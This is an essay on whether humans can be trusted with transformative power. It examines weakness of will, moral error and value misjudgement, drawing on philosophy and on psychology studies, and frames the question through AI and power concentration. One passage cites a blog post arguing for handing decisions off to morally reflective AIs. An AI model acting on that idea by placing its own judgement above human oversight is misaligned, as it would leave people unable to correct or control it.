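# Can humans be trusted with transformative power? Weak will, moral error and misjudged values

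## The question and the ways a decision maker can fail

Political philosophers have long asked whether people are fit to hold very great power over one another. The broadest version of the question is whether anyone should trust a person, a group or humanity as a whole with enough power to reshape the future. People act against their own judgement, hold mistaken views about right and wrong, and often assume that others want what they want themselves. Because these grounds for doubt are so varied, philosophers, psychologists, economists and political scientists have all worked on parts of the question.

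Artificial intelligence has made the question a practical one. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power", and that it was "deeply unclear" whether its social, political and technological systems had the maturity to wield it. He thinks the odds are good if people act carefully, but only if AI leaders and governments are more candid about the dangers than they are today, Axios reported in *Behind the Curtain*.

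People doubted whether humans could be trusted with power long before AI. In 1784, Immanuel Kant compared human beings to crooked timber, from which a carpenter could build "nothing entirely straight", and *The crooked timber of mankind* (2009) takes its title from that line. *The Crooked Wood of Humankind* (2009), a commentary in *Harper's*, treats the image as almost incidental and finds Kant's main thought in the sentence before it, that human beings need a master. The two thoughts are hard to reconcile, because any master Kant's contemporaries could have found would have been another human being with the same flaws.

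### What makes power transformative

Transformative power is the ability to determine how society develops for very many people, perhaps permanently. It differs from ordinary power in that it operates on a larger scale, its results are harder to reverse, and no outsider can stop the holder. A finance minister doesn't have transformative power, because although she can impoverish millions, voters can remove her and a successor can rewrite her budget. Nor does a surgeon, who can do something irreversible but only to one patient at a time and with a hospital's oversight.

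The word "transformative" comes from writing about AI, where it first described the scale of a change. Holden Karnofsky used it in 2016 for AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, and Allan Dafoe used it in 2018 for AI that could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth or power. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone found such definitions too vague about how radical a change must be, and made irreversibility the main criterion. They call a social change "practically irreversible" if, once it has happened, no motivated group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo it. They distinguish this from how many areas of life the change affects. Electricity spread into almost every activity, and abolishing it now would probably cause a catastrophic number of deaths. Nuclear weapons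 have few uses, but they permanently changed great powers' calculations about war.

An irreversible change can be good or bad. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also discuss lock-in, the point at which changing course becomes extremely difficult, and they use the term neutrally. One of their examples is the QWERTY keyboard, which was patented in 1878 and is still on most desks. A locked-in decision removes the chance to repair a mistake, so the decision maker's reliability matters more than it would if someone could try again next year.

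The outside checks on a ruler include courts, voters, rival states and, less obviously, subordinates. Amodei points out that present-day autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and that people often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be. He fears a world with too few "fingers on the button", in which one person or a handful could run an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. He has the same fear about democracies, whose safeguards against turning the army on the population might fail if very few people are needed to operate the tools. A constitution could stay unchanged but lose one of the main things that had made it effective, the need for subordinates to cooperate.

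### Who might hold it

The holder of transformative power could be one person, a small group, or humanity acting through its institutions. Amodei lists organisations as worrying candidates: first the Chinese Communist Party, then democracies that are competitive in AI, then undemocratic countries with large data centres, then AI companies, which he thinks lack a state's legitimacy (its standing to decide for others). Naming an organisation does not settle who decides, because a government or company may formally have a cabinet or board while one person makes the decisions in practice.

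The distinction matters because different evidence bears on each case. For a single ruler, the evidence is mostly the psychology of one person. Members of a small group can correct each other, or they can share a blind spot and grow more confident in it. Humanity as a whole is the strangest case, because it has no court or electorate above it. It would hold power over beings who cannot vote, including people not yet born and, as the Cambridge philosophers Huw Price and Karina Vold point out, the many other sentient creatures on the planet, to which humans already do terrible things.

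Speaking of trust in a group or a species also raises a conceptual difficulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, most philosophers would accept talk of trusting groups or governments only to the extent that such trust shares important features with trust between persons, so we have to start with the personal case.

### Relying on someone and trusting them

The modern discussion of trust starts with Annette Baier's 1986 article *Trust and Antitrust*. Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. Baier observes that if he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, much less betrayed them, because they relied on him without trusting him. Relying on someone means planning on the assumption that they will behave in a certain way, whether from habit, fear, greed or some other cause. For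 Baier, trust is reliance on another person's good will, which means accepting that they could do harm but not expecting them to. In her later Tanner Lectures, *Trust*, she describes trust as also involving a belief in the other person's competence and a willingness to stay within their power and leave them discretion.

Trust is hard to explain in terms of good will. People trust strangers without supposing that the strangers feel anything for them, and a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting the victim. Katherine Hawley, a philosopher at St Andrews, explained trust in terms of commitment instead. The University of St Andrews' *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment* summarises her account, on which trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to follow through. Distrusting them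 means believing they have the commitment but not relying on them to meet it. If they have no commitment, neither trust nor distrust is appropriate. Hawley (2016), in *Trust, Distrust, and Epistemic Injustice*, gives the example of a neighbour who has never offered to write Hawley's chapter for her. Hawley neither trusts nor distrusts her to write it. But if the same neighbour promises to turn her music off at midnight and never does, Hawley distrusts her.

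Hawley allows that commitments can come with a role and can be unwelcome, so a ruler may acquire commitments to a population by taking charge of it, without making a promise. *Political Trust, Commitment and Responsiveness* (2019) develops a similar view of politicians and officials. On this view, to trust them is mainly to judge what their commitments are and whether they are fulfilling those commitments, and only secondarily to judge whether they wish to serve anyone's interests.

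The commitment account also has counterexamples. Andrew Kirton describes an enlisted sailor in the water after his ship sank. The navy rescuers had a duty to pick up the officers first, but the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats, so the sailor trusted the rescuers to ignore that duty. They followed it, and he felt betrayed. If Kirton is right, a ruler could keep every commitment of the office and still betray the people they govern.

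Baier and Hawley agree, though, that trusting someone means giving them discretion, and this aspect of trust matters most for transformative power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the related point that, past some threshold, the more one person monitors and constrains another, the less she trusts him. Citizens who can dismiss their government do not have to trust it very much, because they can rely on its fear of losing office. Without elections, courts and subordinates who might refuse orders, they can no longer rely on that fear, and they have to trust the ruler whether or not they have grounds to.

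### What a trustworthy ruler would need

Someone is trustworthy if they are reliably competent and well motivated in what others entrust to them, including when nobody can check. Trustworthiness is a property of the person, while trust is an attitude others have towards them, so people can easily trust someone who is not trustworthy.

Hawley (2015), in *(Un)trustworthiness and (In)competence*, argues that trustworthiness depends on knowledge, skill and self-control as much as on honesty and good will. She gives the mild examples of a very nice person who misses deadlines because he cannot refuse requests, and a person who greatly overrates his abilities. She suspects that many people are untrustworthy in these honest ways far more often than through deliberate deceit. Competence also includes some sense of one's own limits. In her later chapter, Hawley notes that people expect a trustworthy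 informant to speak only on matters she knows about, and the same expectation seems reasonable for someone who gives orders.

A decision maker's motives can go wrong without malice. Baier imagines a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting it. His intentions may be entirely good, but he has taken charge of something that nobody gave him to look after. Rulers with large plans for their people are open to the same complaint.

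A decision maker also needs steadiness, which means staying competent and well motivated when conditions change. Hawley's mention of self-control covers part of this. *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, by the AI safety writer Wei Dai, raises a more radical worry. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike those they were trained on, and on inputs designed to fool them, and Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be free of similar problems. This analogy does not by itself show that anyone's values would break down, but it does expose a weakness in the most natural evidence for a ruler's fitness, her record. She built that record in a less powerful office, where colleagues could say no to her and fewer people were trying to manipulate her.

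### One official and a million people

Suppose a single official decides the diet, work and schooling of a million people. No court can overrule her and no election is due. Some of her decisions cannot be undone, since a woman of forty cannot get back the schooling she missed at fourteen. The official is neither cruel nor corrupt, but she signs a bad order that takes children out of school at fourteen and sends them to the mills. She could have come to sign it in at least three ways.

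She may sign while believing that she should not. After long thought, she has concluded that children should stay at school until sixteen, but the mills are short of workers, their owners visit her every week, and she finds it unpleasant to refuse them. Philosophers call this failure akrasia, or weakness of will, which means acting freely and intentionally against one's own judgement of what is best.

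Or she may have been wrong about what is best. She thinks society owes less education to labourers' children than to clerks' children, and she acts on that belief with perfect resolve. This is moral error, a false or indefensible belief about what is right, good or owed to others. Strength of will does not help her, since a weaker-willed official with the same belief might have put the order off.

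The last possibility is that she was wrong about what the people want. She rightly believes that families should have a large say. But because she left school early and was glad of the wages, she assumes that most families would choose the same. In fact, most would give up a good deal to keep a child in class. This is value misjudgement, a wrong belief about what someone, usually another person, values or prefers. She could make the same mistake with the canteen menus by filling them with the plain food she likes.

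The fourteen-year-olds see the same order in every case, but the remedies have little in common. The weak-willed official needs something to hold her to her own conclusion. Somebody would have to change the second official's mind about justice, and she sees no need to change it. The third could ask the families, if it occurred to her that there was anything to ask. The first is untrustworthy because she lacks steadiness, and the third because she lacks competence. The second lacks moral competence, which the philosopher Karen Jones includes among the skills that trust can require. In some versions of the story her motives are also at fault, because she cares too little about labourers' children to examine her beliefs about them.

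### The argument for distrust

These failings are the raw material for a general argument against giving anyone transformative power. It runs as follows.

1. Human beings are prone to weakness of will, moral error and value misjudgement.
2. Power magnifies the effects of these failings.
3. Nothing in the holder of power reliably corrects them.
4. So no human being should hold transformative power unchecked.

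Price and Vold briefly state the first two premises. They call humans "far from reliably human-friendly" and warn that superintelligent machines that behaved no better than people would amplify "the dark sides of our own fallible natures". They are writing about the values designers should give machines, but a person with as much power as such a machine would raise the same concern.

Premise 2 is only about effects. It could be true even if the official were no weaker and no more mistaken than her neighbours, because their mistakes affect only their own households. Whether power also makes its holders worse people is a separate claim, which would strengthen premise 1 for the people whose failings do the most damage. Premise 3 concerns the ruler's own intelligence, conscience, good intentions and self-knowledge. It leaves open whether courts or voters could correct her failings, which is why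 the conclusion includes the word "unchecked".

All three failings support premise 1, but they support the other premises in different ways. Weakness of will counts most towards premise 3. The official who signs against her own judgement already has the right answer, so more knowledge or more time to reflect would not obviously stop her. Moral error supports premise 3 for a different reason. A false moral belief feels just like a true one to the person who holds it, so her conscience will approve the order. Value misjudgement contributes most to premise 2. Someone who orders her own dinner by her own tastes makes no mistake, but she does make one if she orders for others that way, and the mistake grows with the number of people who have to eat what she chose.

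The argument also depends on who holds the power. If the holder is one person, premise 3 is a claim about psychology. If the holder is humanity as a whole, it is a much stronger claim, because the holder then includes courts, elections and a free press, and the premise implies that these too do not reliably correct human error. A reader could therefore accept the argument about the official but reject it about humanity. In either case, the conclusion also requires the assumption that some arrangement other than an unchecked human ruler would do better.

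## Weakness of will: acting against one's own judgement

Philosophers have argued since Plato about whether someone like the official, who signs the school order against her own judgement, can exist. If she thinks refusing would be better and nobody is forcing her, it is hard to explain why she signs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) compares this kind of choice with more ordinary ones, such as a traveller picking the more expensive holiday or a diner picking the less healthy dessert. Those choices are easy to understand because price and health are only part of what the traveller and the diner care about. The official's choice is odd because she has already taken everything into account and still does what she thinks worse. Philosophers call her conclusion her "better judgement", meaning her judgement about which option is better, even if that judgement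 is a bad one.

### Can anyone knowingly do worse?

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates claims that nobody who knows or even believes that a better course is open to them will carry on with a worse one. When people say that pleasure overcame them, he thinks they have measured it wrongly. Pleasures close at hand look bigger than they are, just as nearby objects do, and a person skilled at measuring them would not go wrong. On this view, the official gave too much weight to the mill owners' anger on Thursday and too little to the loss of schooling that the children will feel over forty years. Better knowledge would prevent her mistake, and weakness of will would not be a separate reason to distrust people with power.

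Aristotle objected that Socrates' view plainly contradicts what we observe. He kept part of it, though, comparing the akratic person's knowledge to that of someone asleep or drunk, who has it but is not using it. He also described two types of akratic person. The weak type deliberates and reaches a conclusion but fails to stick to it, while the impetuous type is carried away before deliberating. The difference matters for designing safeguards, because a compulsory waiting period would give an impetuous official time to think. A weak official has already deliberated, so an extra week would mostly give the mill owners time to lobby her again.

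Aristotle also compared the akratic person to a city that passes all the right decrees and has good laws but never applies them, and the wicked person to a city that applies its laws, which are bad. He thought the akratic person was the better of the two.

The twentieth-century moral philosopher R. M. Hare revived Socrates' position with a new argument. He argued that we judge what we ought to do in order to guide what we do. Someone who accepts "I ought to refuse" therefore accepts an instruction to herself, "let me refuse", and nobody sincerely accepts such an instruction without following it when they can. So if the official signs, either she couldn't help it or she never sincerely judged that she ought to refuse. Hare's example of someone who couldn't help it is Medea, whom he takes to be powerless against her emotions. In the insincere cases, he thought, people use "ought" as if in inverted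 commas, to mean only that most people would say they ought to do it.

Some officials act under a compulsion, and so not freely. Others are hypocrites who praise schooling in speeches but don't care about it, and so have no judgement to act against. Neither case is akrasia, and nor is that of an official who believed in schooling on Monday but sincerely thinks by Friday that the mills matter more. She has changed her mind, so her action conflicts only with a past judgement. These people can be very hard to tell apart from outside, since all of them sign, and the psychologist Daniel Batson's coin-flip experiments suggest that people will go to some trouble to look moral even to themselves.

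But Hare needed every apparent case of akrasia to be one of these, and that is hard to believe. In J. L. Austin's counterexample, ice cream is served at an Oxford high table in one segment per person. Austin is tempted to take two and does, without snatching them or wolfing them down. He observes that people often give in to temptation "with calm and even with finesse".

### Davidson's three claims

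Donald Davidson, in a 1970 paper that shaped most later work, agreed with Austin that akrasia happens. He wanted to explain why it seems impossible. He set out two principles that most people find plausible, and they appear to contradict the plain fact that people act akratically:

1. If someone wants to do *a* more than *b*, and believes they are free to do either, then they will intentionally do *a* if they intentionally do either.
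2. If someone judges that *a* would be better than *b*, then they want to do *a* more than *b*.
3. People sometimes intentionally do *b* although they judge that, all things considered, *a* would be better.

The official judges that refusing would be better, so the second claim implies that she wants to refuse more than she wants to sign. The first claim then implies that she will refuse if she does either. Yet she signs, which the third claim allows.

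Davidson's solution is to treat "all things considered" judgements as conditional. They have the form "in the light of everything I have considered, refusing looks better", which is different from concluding outright that refusing *is* better. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with Hercule Poirot, who might say that all the evidence so far points to Colonel Mustard without yet concluding that Mustard did it. The first two principles apply only to outright conclusions, so they don't rule out acting against a conditional judgement. Like Poirot, the akratic official sees where her reasons point, but she never concludes outright that refusing is better.

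According to Davidson, she is still irrational because she breaks what he calls the principle of continence, that people should do what they judge best given all the available relevant reasons. She has a reason to sign, since refusing is unpleasant, but even in her own view she has no reason to sign *rather than* refuse.

Most philosophers since have thought that this leaves out too much. Michael Bratman describes Sam, who is deep into a bottle of wine although he has to be up early. When a friend asks how he can think it best to drink, Sam replies that he thinks it would be best to stop, but he is drinking anyway. Sam seems to have taken Poirot's last step, and Davidson has to deny that he has. Alfred Mele gives up the tight link between judging and wanting. He argues that a desire can be much stronger than the person thinks its object deserves, particularly when the reward is close. This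 keeps Socrates' point about nearness without requiring the person to be mistaken about anything. But if a desire is completely out of line with what someone values, acting on it starts to look like compulsion again.

Mele's account is more believable as psychology, and it is enough to support the argument for distrust, which requires only that a ruler can fail to act on correct convictions.

### Giving up a resolution

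Richard Holton argued in 1999 that philosophers had been studying the wrong thing, because ordinary people use "weakness of will" to mean giving up a resolution too easily. A resolution is an intention formed to hold out against feelings one expects to have later. If someone decides on Monday to run on Tuesday, because she knows she will feel lazy, she has made a resolution. On Holton's account, she is weak-willed if she then stays at home because she feels lazy, but not if she stays at home because she has broken her leg.

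Weakness in this sense does not require conflict at the time of acting. Suppose the official resolves on Monday to turn the mill owners away, but on Friday she persuades herself that a few years in a mill never hurt anyone, and signs the order. She has broken her resolution but is not akratic, because she agrees with the order when she signs it. Alison McIntyre thinks that this is usually worse than clear-eyed akrasia. Someone who gives in but admits that it is wrong still recognises her reasons for refusing, while the official no longer does, so her weakness of will has led to moral error.

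Ordinary usage turned out to be more complicated than Holton first thought. In *What in the world is weakness of will?*, Holton and May tested how people apply the phrase and concluded that their usage depends on several factors, not a single definition. *Akrasia and Ordinary Weakness of Will* defends Aristotle's view that akrasia is the central failure, and argues that a broken resolution is a failed attempt to deal with it. Both failures matter when judging a ruler, because in either case the people she governs cannot count on what she has decided.

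### How often people fail to do what they intend

Psychologists have measured related failures in daily life, although none of their measures counts akrasia directly. In *Everyday Temptations*, Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues (2012) gave 205 adults in and around Würzburg, Germany, a handheld device that signalled seven times a day for a week. At each signal, participants reported any desire they had felt in the past half hour. They rated how strong it was and how much it conflicted with their goals, and said whether they had tried to resist it and whether they had acted on it, even in part. They reported 7,827 desires, most often to eat, sleep or drink.

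According to In-Mind's *Yielding to temptation*, about a third of people's desires conflict with other goals, and people fail to suppress about one in six of these conflicting desires. Self-control usually worked, but at that rate each Würzburg participant would have given in about twice during the week, among the 38 or so desires they reported.

Participants called only 6.3% of their desires irresistible. This is some evidence against Hare, whose theory requires apparent weakness of will to be compulsion or insincerity, but the figure covers all desires, not just those people regretted acting on. A desire can also conflict with a person's goal without the person judging that giving in would be worse. A dieter may sincerely think that a birthday is worth a slice of cake. The participants were also mostly students, with an average age of 25, and their temptations were small.

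Research on intentions comes closer to Holton's kind of weakness. Sheeran and Webb (2016) reviewed this work in *The Intention–Behavior Gap* and concluded that people do not always do what they intend. An earlier review by Sheeran, summarised by Prestwich (2015), covered exercise, condom use and cancer screening. A median of 47% of people who intended to act did not, while only 7% of those who intended not to act acted anyway. The gap therefore comes mostly from good intentions that people fail to carry out.

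Those figures cannot show whether intentions cause behaviour, so *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) reviewed 47 experimental tests in which a treatment had strengthened people's intentions. On average, intentions rose by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but behaviour changed by only about half as much. Some of the shortfall arises because people forget, fall ill, cannot get an appointment or reconsider for good reasons, none of which is weakness of will. The 47% is therefore better read as an upper limit on weakness of will in those settings than as an estimate of it.

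### Ethics professors

If knowing more about ethics strengthened people's will to act on it, professional ethicists should behave better than their colleagues, or at least live closer to their own principles. Schwitzgebel and Rust tested this in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011) by surveying professors in five American states. They received answers from 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments, a response rate of 58%. The professors first rated actions on a nine-point scale from very morally bad to very morally good, and then reported their own behavior.

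Meat produced the most striking results. Sixty per cent of the ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the non-philosophers. But when Schwitzgebel and Rust asked about their last evening meal, 37% of the ethicists reported eating such meat, compared with 33% of the other philosophers and 45% of the non-philosophers. The groups differed much less in conduct than in opinion. The ethicists' views still had some connection with their diets, since 27% of them reported eating no mammal meat at all, about twice the share among non-philosophers.

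The results for charity were similar. Ethicists were the most likely to call giving away a tenth of one's income good (89%, against 73% of non-philosophers). But among those who reported giving anything, ethicists gave 3.7% of their income and non-philosophers 3.6%. Ethicists also showed the weakest correlation between how much they thought a typical professor should give and how much they said they gave (0.33, against 0.62 for non-philosophers). The researchers offered half the sample a $10 donation to charity in return for a completed survey, but the ethicists' response rate was 59% with or without the offer.

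Schwitzgebel and Rust measured how reliable the professors' self-reports were by sending them three emails that appeared to come from students. Of 122 professors who claimed to answer every student email and had received all three messages, only 31% replied to all three. The groups' average scores across seven kinds of behaviour were almost equal, at 4.4, 4.3 and 4.5 out of seven.

Hou, Ding and Yu (2022) recount in *The moral behavior of ethics professors* that Schönegger and Wagner repeated the study in 2019 with 417 professors in German-speaking countries, and again found that ethicists behaved no better on the great majority of issues. The exception was meat, where the German-speaking ethicists held stricter views and also reported eating less of it. Hou and colleagues then ran their own version in mainland China and again found few differences in conduct, though only about 8% of the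 professors they contacted replied. Only five of their 368 respondents thought that eating meat was morally bad, so for nearly all of them, eating it did not go against their own judgement.

Ethicists who fall short of their own moral principles are not necessarily akratic. A professor can think that eating meat is morally bad and still judge, all things considered, that she has good enough reason to eat it. Schwitzgebel has suggested elsewhere that most people aim to be about as moral as their peers, and someone can achieve that aim while falling well short of her stated principles. It is also possible that ethicists would behave worse than average without their training. Still, the studies undermine the hope that moral education will reliably produce good conduct. The best available evidence gives no sign that philosophers, whom Plato wanted to rule, would keep to their principles better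 than other academics.

### Does willpower run down?

If one influential theory is right, weakness of will is a particular danger for busy rulers. In 1998, Roy Baumeister and colleagues proposed that self-control draws on a limited resource that runs down with use, an effect they called ego depletion. In their best-known experiment, they sat hungry participants near freshly baked chocolate cookies and told some of them to eat only radishes. Those participants later gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about eight minutes, compared with about nineteen for those who had been free to eat the chocolate. On this theory, an official who has refused lobbyists all day is more likely to give in to the last one.

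In a study of daily life, Hofmann, Vohs and Baumeister (2012) also found that the more often and more recently people had exercised self-control, the less successfully they resisted later desires on the same day. But the study was observational, and a day full of temptations may be difficult for other reasons.

Large experiments then failed to find the effect. In *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2016), Hagger and colleagues ran the same test in 23 laboratories with more than 2,000 participants. The average effect was 0.04 of a standard deviation, indistinguishable from zero. Kathleen Vohs, who had co-written the daily-life study, led another test in 36 laboratories with about 3,500 participants, and the effect was again close to zero. These experiments used short laboratory tasks, so months without sleep might still damage a ruler's self-control. But the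 results remove the main reason for thinking that willpower is depleted with each use. Some philosophers now describe self-control as a set of skills, which need not take much effort to exercise.

### Huckleberry Finn

Acting against one's judgement may not always be a defect. The standard example comes from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, which Jonathan Bennett brought into philosophy in 1974. Huck, a white boy from a slave state, is travelling down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from Miss Watson. Like everyone around him, Huck believes that Jim is Miss Watson's property and that helping him escape is stealing from a woman who never did Huck any harm. His conscience torments him, and he sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. But when he meets two men hunting for runaways, he can't do it. He tells them that the man on his raft is white, and then blames himself for being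 too weak to do right.

This is inverse akrasia, doing the right thing against one's own mistaken judgement of what is best. Huck acts freely and intentionally, even though he thinks he ought to do the opposite. Hare might reply that Huck is only repeating what the town would say. Huck's guilt makes that hard to accept, since people do not usually suffer so much over rules they don't believe in.

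Philosophers disagree about how much credit Huck deserves. Bennett saw a conflict between a bad morality and natural sympathy, in which sympathy happened to win. Nomy Arpaly gives Huck more credit. On the raft, he has talked with Jim, heard his hopes and fears, and come to see him as a person much like himself. Huck never turns this into a principle, but it makes him unable to betray Jim. Arpaly thinks he is responding to what makes betrayal wrong, although he could not say so. She argues similarly that a person's best judgement is just one more belief, and that it can be less well supported than the feelings that conflict with it, so following those feelings can be the more rational choice. Traditionalists answer that someone who ignores her own conclusion has reasoned badly, even if, like Huck, she ends up doing the right thing.

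A strong will makes rulers do what they think best, which is dangerous when they are wrong. Bennett contrasts Huck with Heinrich Himmler, who regarded pity for his victims as a temptation and urged SS officers to overcome it. People can also be strong-willed in acting against their best judgement, as *Strong-willed Akrasia* (Yao, 2017) discusses. Huck comes close to this later in the novel, when he tears up a letter telling Miss Watson where Jim is, decides that he will go to hell for it, and sticks to his decision.

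A strong will makes a ruler safer only if it prevents more wrong actions than it causes. Suppose that a ruler faces many yes-or-no decisions and that her judgement is right in a proportion *p* of them. She acts against it at a rate *a* when it is right and at a rate *b* when it is wrong, so she does the right thing in *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b* of all cases. With perfect self-control, she would do the right thing in *p* of them, which is an improvement only if *pa* is greater than (1 − *p*)*b*. If *a* and *b* are equal, self-control helps anyone whose judgement is right more than half the time. But suppose she is right 80% of the time, and lapses in 10% of the cases where she is right and 50% of those where she is wrong. She then does the right thing in 82% of cases, and perfect self-control would lower that to 80%.

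Nobody has measured these rates for real rulers, and their lapses may not be like Huck's. Huck gave way because he knew Jim, but an official who governs a million people will never meet most of them, and the people pressing her to give way are those with access to her.

### What changes with power

Temptation probably grows with power, because people who want something from a ruler have good reason to make it pleasant to agree and hard to refuse. This is an inference from their incentives, and the everyday studies did not test it. There is more evidence about restraint. In the Würzburg study, participants were less likely to act on a desire when other people were present. The British Psychological Society's account of the study notes an exception: when the other people were already indulging, participants resisted less and gave in more. If a finding about snacks and cigarettes carries over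 to bribes, a ruler surrounded by courtiers who help themselves would be more likely to give in too. Exploring the Problem Space's *In a nutshell* mentions another result from the study that is relevant to rulers, which is that people with a strong sense of entitlement felt less conflict about their desires and so had less occasion to resist them.

Power also brings help that ordinary people lack. Someone who resolves to exercise has to get up and do it every time. An official who resolves to keep children in school can give the instruction once, and teachers and inspectors will carry it out even on days when her own resolve is weak. She can have her secretary keep the mill owners out of her diary, or require a month's notice before any change to the school-leaving age. Research on self-control gives this approach some support. In the Würzburg study, people who scored high on self-control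 reported weaker desires and less resistance to them, which suggests that they manage by avoiding temptation. The Stanford Encyclopedia likewise cites evidence that planning ahead and outside support may work better than resisting in the moment. This evidence comes from individuals managing their own habits, however, so applying it to governments is an analogy.

The analogy is weakest for a ruler whom nobody can check. Her staff will carry out her lapses as efficiently as her resolutions, so a brief lapse can take thousands of children out of school. A notice period protects against this only if she cannot waive it, which is the usual problem with binding oneself in advance.

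Sharing the decision does not remove weakness of will either. Philip Pettit, later joined by Christian List, extended the idea to groups, which can have their own version of it. Suppose a council of three will fund the schools if it agrees both that children should stay in school until sixteen and that the budget can cover the cost. The first member accepts both points, the second accepts only the point about children, and the third accepts only the point about the budget. Each point therefore passes by two votes to one, but the funding fails by the same margin because the second and third members oppose it. The council has acted against what its own judgements require, although each member voted as they thought best.

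## Moral error: being wrong about what is right

A strong will does more good the more often the ruler's judgement is right. The official who thinks labourers' children deserve less schooling has a strong will and a mistaken judgement, and colleagues who grew up with the same ideas won't warn her. Some philosophers think whole societies, including our own, are usually in her position.

### Williams's argument from history

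In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), the moral philosopher Evan Williams made the best-known case that liberal Western societies are probably committing some terrible wrong without knowing it, though he does not claim to know which. By a moral catastrophe he means serious wrongdoing (closer to death or slavery than to insult) that happens on a large scale and for which many members of society share responsibility. American slavery meets the last condition because people who owned no slaves still bought what slaves produced.

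He calls his first argument the inductive worry. It runs roughly as follows.

1. Nearly every past society committed grave wrongs that many of its members sincerely thought acceptable.
2. We are no better placed to see our own wrongs than they were to see theirs.
3. So our society is probably committing grave wrongs too.

In support of premise 1, Williams challenges readers to name one earlier society that did not oppress people for their race, sex, religion or parentage, fight unnecessary wars or exploit foreigners, and routinely torture prisoners, and he doubts that one exists. He admits that he is not a historian and that his claim about sincerity is an impression. The impression is reasonable, because crusaders and inquisitors talked a great deal about justice and honour, and it is hard to believe that all of them were pretending.

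Premise 1 judges the past by today's values, but moral error is no rarer if those values are wrong. A critic writing in The Philosopher asks how we can be sure that slavery is wrong when reflective people with the same basic emotions as ours once thought it acceptable. But if the slave-owning societies were right, the societies that condemn slavery are badly mistaken. As long as there is a single truth about the matter, one side has made a very large error.

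Premise 2 is easier to resist, because modern societies have science, mass education and a record of past mistakes to learn from. Williams replies with the example of the Romans, who thought themselves civilised because, unlike the barbarians, they had abolished human sacrifice. That was real progress, but they still kept slaves and crucified people, and they couldn't tell from the progress they had made how much remained. Williams also expects that the first generation to get everything right will have had parents who got nearly everything right, but his own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted. This is a good reason to expect that some grave errors remain, although it doesn't follow that we make as many as the Romans did.

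### How the chances add up

Williams's second argument, the disjunctive worry, is that a society can make many different moral mistakes, so even if each one is unlikely, it may be likely that we are making at least one. This argument does not depend on history. A society can be wrong about who counts morally, what harms them, how to weigh one person's interests against another's, how to punish, and what it owes to foreigners and future generations. On many of these questions it can err in either direction, for instance by punishing criminals too harshly or too leniently.

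If a society faces *n* independent moral questions and has a chance *e* of being gravely wrong on each, its chance of at least one grave error is 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ. Williams considers 15 questions with 95% confidence on each. The chance of being right on all of them is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%, so the chance of at least one error is about 54%. With 20 questions, it rises to about 64%.

These figures assume that the errors are independent. If they were perfectly correlated, so that a society was right on all twenty questions or wrong on all twenty, the chance of any error would be only 5%. If the questions fell into five independent groups of four, with the answers in each group all right or all wrong, the chance would be about 23%. Williams thinks his own figure is too low, partly because opposite errors exclude each other, which raises the chance of making at least one. But this effect is small.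 Two independent 5% risks give a 9.75% chance of at least one error, while two mutually exclusive ones give 10%.

Moral errors are probably closer to independent than to perfectly correlated. Some do share a cause. A society that wrongly ignored every being unlike an adult human would make mistakes about several kinds of being at once. But whether a country imprisons too many people depends on different facts and principles. The Romans rightly condemned human sacrifice but wrongly accepted slavery, so moral errors do not always occur together.

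Correlation between errors can raise the chance of making none, but it doesn't lower the expected number. With twenty questions and a 5% risk of error on each, the expected number of errors is one, however they are correlated. If they are perfectly correlated, there is a 95% chance of no errors and a 5% chance of twenty. This matters for concentrated power because one ruler's errors are likely to be more closely correlated than those of a society in which different people decide different questions. A ruler with a bad principle will apply it to schools, prisons and foreign policy alike.

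Nobody has measured the 5%. If the risk on each question is only 1%, twenty questions give an 18% chance of at least one grave error, and it takes a hundred to reach 63%. The argument therefore can't establish a particular probability, but it does show that being confident about each of our practices individually doesn't justify being confident about all of them together.

### What we might be wrong about now

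The treatment of animals is the most commonly suggested example of moral error. Americans slaughter about a hundred million pigs a year. Williams points out that if a pig is even a hundredth as conscious as a human, and if the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness, this slaughter is comparable to killing a million people a year.

Defenders of meat-eating have serious replies. Some hold that morality consists of rules that people could agree on for living together, and that animals have no direct claims under these rules because they cannot make agreements. Others argue that an animal with no plans for its future loses little by a painless death, and that most farm animals would never have lived if people did not eat meat. The argument from agreement seems to deny direct claims to human infants too, since they can't make agreements either. The argument about painless death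 is more convincing, but it applies only to farms where the animals' lives are worth living.

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) adds the example of wild animals, which make up almost all sentient beings. The blogger argues that most people have never thought about these animals' suffering, so their indifference is not a considered view. There are good reasons not to interfere with nature now. Nobody knows how to reduce suffering in an ecosystem without causing more of it elsewhere, and it is worse to harm an animal than to let a predator do so. But these reasons don't justify ignoring the question.

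Williams's list also includes the more than a billion people who are desperately poor or horribly oppressed, whom rich countries could help far more than they do. The usual defence is that people have stronger duties to their families and fellow citizens than to strangers, and that governments hold taxes in trust for their own populations. Aid can also keep bad governments in office. Most people accept some priority for those close to them, so the dispute is over how much is reasonable.

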